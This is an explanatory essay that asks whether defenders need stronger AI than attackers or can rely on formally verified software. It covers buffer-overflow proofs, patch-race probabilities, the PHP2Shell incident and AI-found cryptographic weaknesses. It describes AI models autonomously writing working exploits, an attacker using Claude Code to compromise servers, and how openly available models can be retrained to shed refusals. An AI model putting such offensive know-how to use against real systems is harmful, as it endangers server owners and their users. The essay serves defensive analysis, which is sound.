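# Must Defensive AI Out-Think Offensive AI, or Can Verified Software Close the Gap?

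## What are the two ways to defend software against a capable attacker?

Software security is the practice of keeping programs from doing what their owners forbid, even when someone is trying to make them do it. This became harder in 2026 because AI systems can now find and exploit flaws faster than most defenders can fix them. Such a flaw is called a vulnerability, an exploit is a working input or program that uses it, and a patch is a changed version of the software that removes it. Most definitions of *vulnerability* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also include weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and controls, which code changes can't fix.

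Defenders have two strategies. The first is to find vulnerabilities in the software they already run and patch them before an attacker exploits them. This works on any program, however old or badly written, but a patch protects only those who install it. Schneier (2026) points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that large organisations test updates before installing them, and that many internet-connected devices have no security team or cannot be patched.

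The other strategy is to build software in which a whole class of flaws cannot occur, and to prove it. Governments have begun to push in this direction. The *Secure by Design Alert* from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, calls buffer overflows, a common class of flaw, "unforgivable". It urges manufacturers to eliminate them at the design stage because relying on later fixes is unsustainable.

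### A sixteen-byte buffer

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside to hold data. Suppose a server accepts messages from strangers. Each message starts with a 64-bit number, n, which announces how many bytes follow, and a routine copies those n bytes into a buffer with room for 16. In C, a language that leaves such limits to the programmer, the routine might look like this:

```c
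void receive(uint64_t n, const uint8_t *src) {
    uint8_t buf[16];
    for (uint64_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        buf[i] = src[i];
    /* ... use buf ... */
}
```

The buffer has positions 0 to 15. If a stranger sends n = 40, the loop fills those positions and writes the remaining 24 bytes into the memory that follows. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, calls this fault a "classic buffer overflow". On many machines, the memory just past the buffer includes the return address, which is where the processor continues when the routine ends. Because the stranger chose the bytes, they can replace that address with one of their choice.

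Forty random bytes will probably crash the server. An exploit that makes the server run the stranger's own commands is harder to write because the extra bytes have to be exactly right for that machine. Compilers and operating systems add obstacles, such as shuffling where things sit in memory, but MITRE warns that none of these is a complete solution. The fault is old, but MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) still ranks the classic overflow 11th and the wider category of writing outside a buffer 5th.

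One line at the top of the routine repairs it:

```c
    if (n > 16) return;
```

Programmers call this a bounds check. A tester can now send 17, 40, a million and the largest possible number, and see that the routine rejects them all. That is good evidence, but it covers only four of the 2^64 (about 18 quintillion) possible values. At a billion tests a second, trying every value would take about 585 years.

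In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) did the same kind of calculation for a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. He found that testing all 2^54 pairs would take a computer of the time more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". Taken literally, that is too strong, because, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, a test of every possible input would itself be a proof when the number of inputs is finite. A million machines could test every value of n in about five hours, but if the message contained a second 64-bit number, they would need some 10^16 years.

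Even an obvious one-line check can go wrong, and mistakes tend to show up on rare values. Suppose the programmer also allows for an 8-byte header, with 24 bytes of space in total, and writes `if (n + 8 > 24) return;` instead. This looks equivalent, but 64-bit numbers wrap round to 0 after 2^64 − 1. When n is 2^64 − 8, the sum n + 8 comes out as 0 and the check lets the message through. Only eight values of n have this effect, so a random test would hit one about once in two quintillion tries.

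An experienced tester would catch that slip by trying extreme values, but the rare values that cause failures in real programs are less obvious. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes one in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. The code divides each frame of video into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame. If a frame has 65,536, one real slice is numbered 65,535, so the program treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside its buffer. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. FFmpeg is among the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world, yet every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the flaw for sixteen years. Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic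 gave to selected partners in April 2026, found it.

### What a proof covers

A proof begins with a specification: a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, or must never do. For the copying routine a modest one would be:

> For every n from 0 to 2^64 − 1, and for every message, each position i that the routine writes satisfies 0 ≤ i < 16.

With the correct bounds check in place, the proof needs two cases, which together cover every possible n. If n is greater than 16, the routine returns before it writes anything, so there is no position to check. If n is 16 or less, the loop writes position i only while i < n, so i < 16 for every write. The counter i starts at 0 and only goes up, so it is never negative.

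The proof would be no longer if n had 128 bits. It avoids the 585 years because it uses the text of the program, whereas a tester sees only inputs and outputs. Dijkstra proposed this remedy himself, arguing that no one can convincingly demonstrate that a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box. Anyone trying to prove the faulty check correct would immediately get stuck at the vulnerability, because n + 8 ≤ 24 does not imply n ≤ 16 when numbers wrap round.

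Formal verification is this kind of reasoning with a computer checking every step: it proves that a program meets its specification on every input the proof covers. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. In Lean, the arithmetic at the heart of the second case looks like this:

```lean
theorem in_bounds (n i : Nat) (h1 : n ≤ 16) (h2 : i < n) : i < 16 :=
  Nat.lt_of_lt_of_le h2 h1
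```

The first line states the claim that if n ≤ 16 and i < n, then i < 16. The second line proves it by applying a rule from Lean's library (if a < b and b ≤ c, then a < c) to the two assumptions in the right order. A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel or proof checker, confirms that the assumptions fit the rule and that the result matches the claim, without any information about buffers. A full verification must also connect these symbols to what the C code does when it runs, which takes much more text.

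The specification above covers only writing, so it permits things that the server's owner would not want. If a stranger announces 16 bytes and sends 3, the routine may read 13 bytes of somebody else's data from adjacent memory. Memory safety means that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use, so guaranteeing it here also requires that the message really contains n bytes. But a routine that copied nothing would still be memory-safe. Ruling that out requires specifying functional correctness, which means that the program computes exactly what it should. In this case, whenever n ≤ 16, the first n bytes of the buffer must end up equal to the first n bytes of the message.

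Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that once machines write the proofs, the main difficulty will be knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about.

The protection a proof gives also depends on the trusted computing base, which NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For a verified program, it is useful to include everything that must be correct for the proof to protect it. For the copying routine, this means the specification, the proof checker, the processor, any unproved code the routine relies on, and the machine model, which is the mathematical description of how the processor and operating system behave. It also includes the compiler that translates the C into machine instructions, unless the compiler has its own proof. A mistake in any of these can leave the server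 open to attack while the proof remains valid.

### Four abilities

Out-thinking an attacker can involve four different abilities, and a person or an AI can be good at one and poor at another.

Finding a flaw means noticing that nothing limits n, or that n + 8 can wrap around. Exploiting it means working out what lies beyond the buffer on a particular machine and choosing bytes that give the attacker control of the program instead of just crashing it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that an attacker needs both skills. A model can be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues report that an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had found a batch of vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment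 with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

Finding a proof is also a search, and it can be a very hard one. According to Kleppmann, the proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had verified by 2009, took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C. That is about half a person-day per line of code. Checking a proof is mechanical. Tegmark says in *Provably Safe AI* that a program of about 300 lines of Python can do it, however complicated the proof. The checker does not need to become more capable as proofs get harder, because it only accepts each step or rejects the proof.

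The two strategies rely on these abilities very differently. A defender who patches has to be good at finding flaws. How good depends on the attacker, because one flaw that the attacker finds and the defender misses may be enough for an attack to succeed. Skill at exploitation also helps the defender, because a working exploit shows that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false alarms partly to this skill.

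A defender who relies on proofs needs someone to find the proof, which may take great ability. How much ability depends on the program and its specification, not on how smart the attacker is. The defender who runs the software only needs to check the proof, and a weak computer can do that even when the proof comes from a far stronger AI that nobody trusts.

Some writers doubt that the second strategy is available at all. Saghir argues in *The verification asymmetry* that a single example is enough to show that a flaw exists, while nobody can check that all the flaws are gone. This is true of much defensive work. An analyst who reads through a network's logs and gives the all-clear cannot prove that the network is safe. But the claim is wrong about code. In the copying routine, for example, a checker can confirm in an instant that none of the 18 quintillion possible values of n overflows the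 buffer. How much of the software that matters can be checked this way is still an open question.

### Where people disagree

One camp holds that defenders need the stronger AI. The programmer antirez argues that repeated runs of a weak model soon stop finding anything new, however much computing power one buys, so better models and faster access to them will decide the outcome. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, also sees defence as a race, but says that to harden a system, its owner must spend more money on AI searches for exploits than attackers will.

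Others think that proving software correct ends the race between attackers and defenders. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that "defenders lose" a contest of bug-finding, and that critical components should instead be proved correct before anyone ships them. Galois does formal verification commercially, so it has a stake in that conclusion. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* (Chlipala, 2026) argues more generally that proving software meets almost any useful specification also rules out takeover attacks that the specification's author never thought of.

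A third view is that proofs only shift the race between attackers and defenders to other weaknesses. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an attacker can still exploit differences between a proved program's specification and the real world, or use a side channel, a leak through timing, power use or some other physical effect. Schneier, writing about software that AI has patched until it is nearly flawless, likewise expects attackers to target its users and loopholes that the system technically allows.

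## If defenders only find and patch flaws, do they need the stronger AI?

Defenders who rely on patching are racing attackers to find each flaw first. Having a stronger AI than the attacker helps but is not enough, because defenders have to find nearly everything an attacker might find, and users have to install the fixes in time.

### What AI can find and exploit

In the Firefox comparison of April 2026, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 wrote 2. The comparison measured only exploitation, using flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already patched. Opus was already good at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 bugs that it had found, and all of them were real.

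They also ran a test that needs both skills. Each model got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects, and the testers graded the worst crash in each run from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached grade 1 in 150 to 175 cases, grade 2 in about 100 and grade 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at grades 1 and 2, and took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. The skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning, so a company that builds a better general model will probably find that it is also better at hacking.

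These searches are cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen problems, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a stranger crash the machine over the network. The prompt was essentially a paragraph asking the model to find a vulnerability. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The company was measuring its own product, but memory errors are hard to exaggerate because a standard tool detects whether one happened.

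Other companies' models can do similar work. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* reports that the researcher Adam Kues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra examine a clean copy of WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. Kues adapted a prompt written for hard mathematics problems. The model found a flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in and developed it into a way to run commands on the server.

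Attackers have such tools too. Daily Security Review's *Google GTIG Documents First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* reports that Google has identified an AI-written exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The script had a textbook style and included a severity score that no standards body had issued. These traits are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

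### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. In October 2026, two flaws in it, together known as PHP2Shell, threatened to let strangers take over servers without logging in.

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that human auditors from outside PHP had already noticed one of the two PHP flaws in 2024. PHP's security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, because the options threatened to break existing programs, create new ways to overload servers or force changes on many third-party extensions. Nobody knew how to use the flaw to take control of a server, so the work kept stalling. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported both flaws. It had built working exploits with some help from AI, and the repair became the team's top priority.

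*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the problem before attackers did. For the flaw from 2024, it is more accurate to say that people using AI showed how dangerous a known problem was. This gives defenders a practical reason to want skill at exploitation, because a working exploit can settle an argument about priorities that a bug report cannot.

The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, planned to publish the patches on October 21, after giving them privately to software distributors and the biggest web hosts. The secret did not quite hold. Poireault (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, gives most of the timeline:

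- **October 17:** one of Amazon's decoy servers, which exist to attract and record attacks, logged an attempt to use the flaws. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them.
- **October 20:** a user of the Hacker News forum posted some details. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the user had not known about the embargo. Calif had also published a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies circulated after the firm deleted it.
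- **October 21, before the release:** exploits reached Amazon's decoys about 12 hours ahead of the patches. Chainguard, a distributor with an advance copy, shipped the fix early, so attackers could study it while most users waited. Its chief executive said that reports of exploitation justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up.
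- **October 21, after the release:** Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had seen thousands of attempts in the preceding ten hours. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours and then millions.

Most attempts seem to have failed. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26 a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, but the confirmed successes were 35 break-ins on decoys that a researcher had deliberately made easy to attack. One security company had withdrawn its claim that attackers used PHP2Shell against a European government agency. The most reliable exploit anyone described came from defenders at the security firm Trail of Bits, who said their unpublished version worked against standard configurations.

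A more serious attack came to light two days later. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how a suspected China-linked attacker listed about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet, narrowed them to 240 suitable targets and took full control of 25 servers, including three in a US government-affiliated network. Researchers found Anthropic's Claude Code on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking platform set up to use two Chinese models. The attacker had written a custom exploit instead of copying a public one.

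Whittaker (2026) concludes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the coordinated release largely worked, but that defenders were lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. Defenders had reliable exploits and 71 days between Calif's report and the patches, and attackers still broke in. On November 23, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened the same line of attack after the patches.

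### How thorough must a defender be?

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of software vulnerabilities, extra investment helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. Attackers benefit while both sides search only a little, because most of what they find is new to the defender. The advantage shifts as the search becomes almost exhaustive, since the defender has then already found and patched nearly everything the attacker finds.

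A small calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other side, and the defender patches everything it finds before the attacker strikes. A flaw is dangerous if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p). The attacker's chance of holding at least one dangerous flaw is

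1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100.

If both sides find 0.1% of the flaws, this chance is about 10%. It rises to 63% at 1% each and is nearly certain at 50% each. It falls back to 63% when both find 99%, and to 10% when both find 99.9%. So a defender no better than the attacker can still be fairly safe if both are extremely thorough. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to follow a similar course, in which defenders gain the advantage after a tumultuous transition.

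The two sides need not be equal. If the defender finds each flaw with probability d and the attacker with probability a, the chance of at least one dangerous flaw is 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^100:

| | Attacker finds 5% | Attacker finds 50% | Attacker finds 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender finds 95%** | 22% | 92% | 99% |
| **Defender finds 99%** | 5% | 39% | 63% |
| **Defender finds 99.9%** | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |

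In the 92% case, the defender searches much better than the attacker, finding 95 flaws on average to the attacker's 50. But it leaves about five, the attacker has an even chance of finding each one, and finding one may be enough. Raising the defender from 95% to 99.9% cuts the risk to about 5%. Even if the attacker then finds every flaw, the risk rises only to 10%. Missing so few flaws protects this defender much more than its lead over the attacker does.

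Defenders cannot tell which row of the table applies to them, because nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains. When a search stops finding new flaws, others may remain that the searcher cannot find.

### Can defenders use up the bugs?

A program of fixed size has a finite number of flaws, and every patch that adds no new ones leaves fewer. With enough such patches, attackers should run out of flaws to exploit. The security analyst Dan Geer asked in 2014 whether vulnerabilities are sparse enough for each repair to make a real difference, or so dense that attackers will hardly notice.

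One test is how often two searchers find the same flaw, because frequent overlap suggests that there are few flaws to find. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 exploits whose owners had kept the underlying flaws secret. Over a year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of those flaws. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) estimated from a different set of over 4,300 vulnerabilities that 15 to 20% have a second discoverer within a year.

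Both figures are far below the level required in the table. If defenders have a 5.7% chance each year of finding a flaw that an attacker holds, they need about 51 years to reach a 95% chance of having found it. At 20% a year, they need about 13 years.

Both studies predate capable AI, which probably raises these rates. Calif, OpenAI, Trail of Bits and the security company Wiz all found the PHP2Shell flaws during 2026, but Poireault describes three of the four as collaborating, so this is weak evidence of how often independent searches overlap.

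Another test is whether old code gets safer. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter followed OpenBSD through seven and a half years of releases. Reports of flaws that had been there from the start became rarer, so depletion is real, but it was slow. The median such flaw survived at least 2.6 years. Two decades later, Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw and dozens of other problems in the same system. Human reviewers had already found many of the flaws they were able to find, but a better searcher could find more. This is the best argument that defenders need the strongest model available, and it fits antirez's claim that repeated runs of a weak model soon stop helping.

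New code also adds new flaws. In the OpenBSD study, 38% of the reported vulnerabilities were introduced after the starting version. Suppose each new release of a program adds five flaws, the defender finds 95% of them and the attacker finds half. The attacker then has a 12% chance of getting a usable flaw from one release and a 72% chance over ten. Safer programming languages can reduce the number of new flaws, and failed attempts to prove code correct expose some flaws that searches miss. Carlini and colleagues hope models can be used to fix bugs before new code ships.

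### When both sides use the same model

The table assumes that the two searches are independent. In practice they overlap, especially if attacker and defender use similar models. Take the defender who finds 95% of flaws and the attacker who finds 50%. If the defender finds 99.9% of the flaws that the attacker finds, the risk drops from 92% to 5%, although neither side has become better at searching. But if the attacker tends to look where the defender did not, and the defender has found only 90% of the flaws that the attacker finds, the risk rises above 99%.

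Attackers and defenders using the same model may not find many of the same flaws, because luck plays a part in each run. Suppose a model finds a particular flaw once in a thousand runs on average. A defender who pays for a thousand runs still has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 runs, or up to roughly $92,000 at the price of the OpenBSD search. This supports Breunig's view that money matters as well as model quality.

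A head start helps because the attacker is still weak while the defender searches. If a defender gets a new model first and goes from finding 95% of flaws to 99.9% while attackers still find only 5%, the risk will be about 5% when attackers reach 50%. If both sides had received the model on the same day, the attacker could have reached 50% before the defender finished searching and patching, which is the case where the risk is 92%.

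This is the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's partners Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project contributed to the PHP2Shell discovery. Searchlight Cyber, the security firm where Kues works, gave only its own customers a two-day lead on the WordPress flaw. The lead was useful because attackers were exploiting the flaw less than two days after the patch came out.

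### Should defenders train AI to hack?

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further than early access. It argues that skilled labour used to be scarce, so criminals either attacked a few valuable targets by hand or hit thousands with crude tools. AI agents can adapt an attack to each of thousands of victims at little extra cost, so criminals can profit even if most attempts fail.

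AI companies try to prevent this by filtering training data, teaching models to refuse and restricting access. Zhuo and colleagues argue that none of these stops an attacker who runs an openly available model on their own machines and retrains it. Defenders therefore need agents that can carry out whole attacks, because a list of possible flaws does not reveal which ones attackers will use. They propose three steps:

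- build benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack;
- train agents specifically to find flaws in real software, instead of putting general models through fixed workflows;
- confine those agents to audited test networks, and use what they learn to train other agents that can only defend.

PHP2Shell supports part of this, since working exploits finally got the flaw from 2024 repaired. A purpose-built hacking agent could leak or be stolen, and the audited networks reduce that risk without removing it. Mythos Preview makes the title's "must" look less urgent, because it became a strong hacker without special training, so defenders may get most of the skill they need from general models. It is harder to decide who should have access to those models, and how early.

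### Patches that nobody installs

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found. Some of the delay was deliberate, because professional reviewers check the most severe findings before Anthropic reports them, to avoid overwhelming volunteer maintainers with unverified reports.

AI can take over some of the repair work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced the results of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. In the final, the teams' systems worked without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws, and the average task cost about $152. However, writing patches quickly does not settle disputes over which side effects to accept. PHP's team had known of one flaw since 2024 and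 was stuck on that question.

Slow installation can erase a defender's lead. Suppose a supplier's AI finds and patches 99.9% of flaws, but a customer installs only 90% of the patches before attackers strike, which closes about 90% of the flaws. Against an attacker who finds half of all flaws, the customer's risk is over 99%, compared with 5% if the customer had installed every patch in time. The customer would be slightly safer with an AI that finds only 95% of flaws, provided they installed its patches instantly.

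Actual patch installation rates can be lower than nine in ten. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 reported versions too old to receive updates. Only 85,000 reported the newest releases available before the emergency patches. These figures measure exposure, not confirmed vulnerability, but the networking company Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never get a patch.

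The organisations that maintain the software are short of people too. Whittaker notes that bug reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while its contributor numbers stay about the same. In May, three months before Calif's report arrived, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant for a new security team. If Zhuo and colleagues are right that AI makes obscure systems worth attacking, small organisations have the most to lose from delay.

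A better bug-finder can do little at this stage, as the 25 servers that the suspected China-linked attacker took over show. Their firewall software contained PHP 8.0, but PHP's official fixes covered only versions 8.2 and later. OffSeq, a site that collects vulnerability reports, also lists emergency patches for 8.0, but firewall owners generally have to wait for their vendor to supply an update. To gain full control, the attacker also needed a second flaw, in Linux, which had been public since May.

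## Why can a proof hold against an attacker smarter than its author?

Patching fails when an attacker finds an input that the defender missed. A proof of correctness avoids this problem by covering every input at once. It has the form:

> For every input x, the program's behaviour on x meets the specification.

A proof can cover every possible input without its author listing the inputs or imagining attacks. The proof for the sixteen-byte buffer split the possible values of n into two cases, and any number an attacker sends falls into one of them. The attacker may be far cleverer than the programmer, may have read both the code and the proof, and may spend a year choosing n, but the proof already covers whatever number they send. Intelligence doesn't help in finding a counterexample to a true theorem, such as an odd number whose square is even, because none exists.

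Real servers are more complicated because an attacker can study each reply before choosing the next message. Proofs deal with this through an invariant, a condition that holds when the program starts and that every step preserves. For a server, it might be that nothing has altered the program's code or its return addresses. The prover shows that this is true at the start and that handling a message never makes it false, whatever the message contains. The invariant therefore holds after any number of messages, however the attacker chooses them.

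A clever attacker can still look for errors in the trusted computing base, such as a flaw in the proof checker or the machine model.

### How a modest specification can stop takeovers

A specification can forbid attacks that its author did not foresee. Attackers have many ways to make a system run their code, and any list of them would soon be out of date. Besides overflowing a buffer, they can insert database commands into a web form (SQL injection), plant a script that other people's browsers will run (cross-site scripting), or chain together fragments of the program's own code to do something new (return-oriented programming).

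Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues in *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* that nobody needs the list. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Someone has proved that a program meets its specification in every possible execution.
2. The specification forbids at least one behaviour, call it BAD, that code on this system could produce.
3. Suppose an attacker finds a way to run any code they like on the system.
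4. The attacker could then run code that does BAD.
5. That execution would violate the specification, which contradicts step 1. So the attack in step 3 cannot exist.

Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require the exact sum for each request, or only that every output be positive. Neither version mentions hacking, but an attacker who could run arbitrary code could make the service return zero, which both versions forbid. A proof that the service meets either version therefore rules out that kind of takeover.

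Step 4 needs a qualification. Chlipala's argument shows that an attacker cannot control the whole system, but controlling one part may be enough to do harm. Suppose engineers place a small filter between the adder and the network to discard everything except positive numbers. They can prove that the system outputs only positive numbers by verifying the filter alone. An attacker who took over the adder could not get a zero past the filter, but might still use the adder's processor to mine cryptocurrency.

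Such barriers are still useful because they let engineers confine code they cannot prove correct. Appel, in *Modular Verification for Computer Security*, describes isolating software behind an operating-system kernel as an alternative to analysing the software itself. He adds that the barrier then needs a proof of functional correctness, not only of safety.

The argument also covers only attacks that give the intruder free choice of what to run. Many attackers want less than that, and whether a proof stops them depends on the specification:

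| What the attacker achieves | Specification: every output is positive | Specification: every request gets its exact sum |
|---|---|---|
| The service outputs 0 | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The service answers 2 + 2 with 7 | Possible | Ruled out |
| The service sends out a password, encoded as a positive number | Possible | Ruled out |
| The service stops answering | Possible | Ruled out |
| The time an answer takes reveals a secret | Possible | Possible |
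| A thief uses the service with a stolen login | Possible | Possible |

The weaker specification stops complete takeovers and little else. The stronger one stops most of the attacks in the table, but it covers only the content of the answers, and their timing can still leak a secret. Chlipala acknowledges that authors sometimes overlook such leaks. An author can forbid them by requiring that changing the secret never changes anything an outsider can observe. But the author must then decide what outsiders can observe, and an attacker may measure something the author left out, such as power use.

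The stolen login is a different problem, because the service works as it should but serves the wrong person. Chlipala's example of a shopping agent has the same limit. A proof that the agent places only orders its user has approved rules out a bug that repeats the last order forever, but it doesn't stop a fraudster from persuading the user to approve a bad order.

### Why checking is easier than finding

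Someone who wants to write 8051 as a product of two smaller numbers can try the primes in order, and will fail with 22 of them before reaching 83, which works. A good mathematician might notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and get the answer in seconds. Either way, checking the answer only takes multiplying 83 by 97. The person who checks doesn't have to know the trick or trust whoever found the answer.

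Finding a proof can be much harder than checking one. If a proof has 50 steps and the prover has ten plausible moves at each, there are 10^50 possible sequences, and most of them lead nowhere. Finding a good one may take great insight, but the checker only has to follow the 50 steps it is given, even if a hostile AI wrote them.

Because proofs are easy to check, AI should also get better at finding them. Saghir points out that models improve fastest at tasks where a computer can score each attempt. Attackers have such a score because an exploit either works or fails. He argues that defenders lack one, since they may learn about a missed attack only months later. But a proof checker gives defenders who write proofs a score as quick and clear as the attacker's, though that score doesn't measure whether the specification was a good one.

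Checking an answer is easy only if it comes in a form that a machine can check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an answer that did not. Mythos Preview took a week to devise a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher. The attack takes far too many steps to run, so two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month checking the reasoning by hand. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that formal proofs in Lean can help with results like this, but an expert often still has to check whether the theorem is the right one.

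### Does Rice's theorem make verification impossible?

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to be an obstacle to such proofs. It concerns properties of what programs do, such as "never outputs zero". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

No tool can always tell whether a program ever outputs zero. Suppose one could. Take any program Q, block its outputs, and add a line at the end that outputs zero. The new program outputs zero exactly when Q finishes running, so the tool could tell whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Chlipala remarks that his own argument uses a similar trick. Both arguments work by attaching a forbidden action to a program and deriving a contradiction.

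Rice's theorem rules out a tool that gives the right answer for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, as the two-case proof for the copying routine shows. A verifier can also avoid the problem by accepting only programs that come with a valid proof, which means rejecting some safe ones. Such a verifier never accepts an unsafe program, and a programmer whose safe program it rejects can rewrite the program or improve the proof.

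How hard it is to prove a program correct depends greatly on who chooses the program. A dozen lines of code can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and output zero if they find one. Proving that this program never outputs zero took mathematicians more than 350 years. A sensible engineer wouldn't make a server's safety depend on such a question. Engineers who plan to prove their code correct write loops with clear limits and keep track of why each step is safe, so the proof follows reasoning they already had in mind. Old code written without a proof in mind can be much harder to verify, and some of it may need rewriting first.

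### Cryptography and its assumptions

Cryptography has long let weak defenders hold off strong attackers. In one method, the one-time pad, the protection is absolute. Suppose the secret is a digit from 0 to 9. The sender adds a random digit that only the receiver knows, and sends only the last digit of the sum. An eavesdropper who sees a 7 learns nothing about the secret, however intelligent they are, because each possible secret could have produced the 7 with exactly one random digit, and all the random digits are equally likely. But the two sides must share a fresh random digit for every digit they send, which is impractical for most uses.

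Everyday cryptography uses short keys and relies on the attacker not having enough time to find them. A cheap phone can encrypt a message with AES and a 128-bit key in an instant. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. But nobody has proved that no faster attack exists.

Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely without sharing a key in advance. Its security proofs typically show that anyone who could break the scheme quickly could also quickly solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. This belief is called a hardness assumption. RSA, one of the best-known schemes, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a number hundreds of digits long. If someone finds a fast way to do this, the proofs that rely on the assumption will still be valid, but they will no longer show that the schemes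 are secure.

Proving such an assumption would also prove that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. That question was still open in early December 2026, although *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports rumours that AI models were close to settling it. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough for cryptography, because factoring could still turn out to be easy.

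Green expects AI to make more progress against public-key schemes than against shared-key ciphers like AES, which designers can make as messy as they like. A public-key scheme needs a mathematical structure that is easy to compute but hard to reverse unless you hold a secret. People have found only a handful of such structures, and Green thinks too few researchers have studied them to be sure that no good attacks remain undiscovered.

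### What AI-assisted cryptanalysis achieved in 2026

Mythos Preview had already found coding errors in several major cryptographic libraries. Formal verification can eliminate such errors, but even flawless code is insecure if the mathematics behind it is weak. In July, Anthropic announced that the model could find mathematical weaknesses too.

Mythos Preview's most important target was HAWK, a scheme for signing messages that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK is meant to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone builds a large enough one. The scheme had survived two years of expert review when Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in the underlying mathematics. Developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000, and the researcher guiding the work was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the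 expected number of operations needed to find the secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the original security, but it would also remove most of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive.

Green points out that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied known tools more thoroughly than people had, so other schemes likely have similar weaknesses that experts could have found but didn't.

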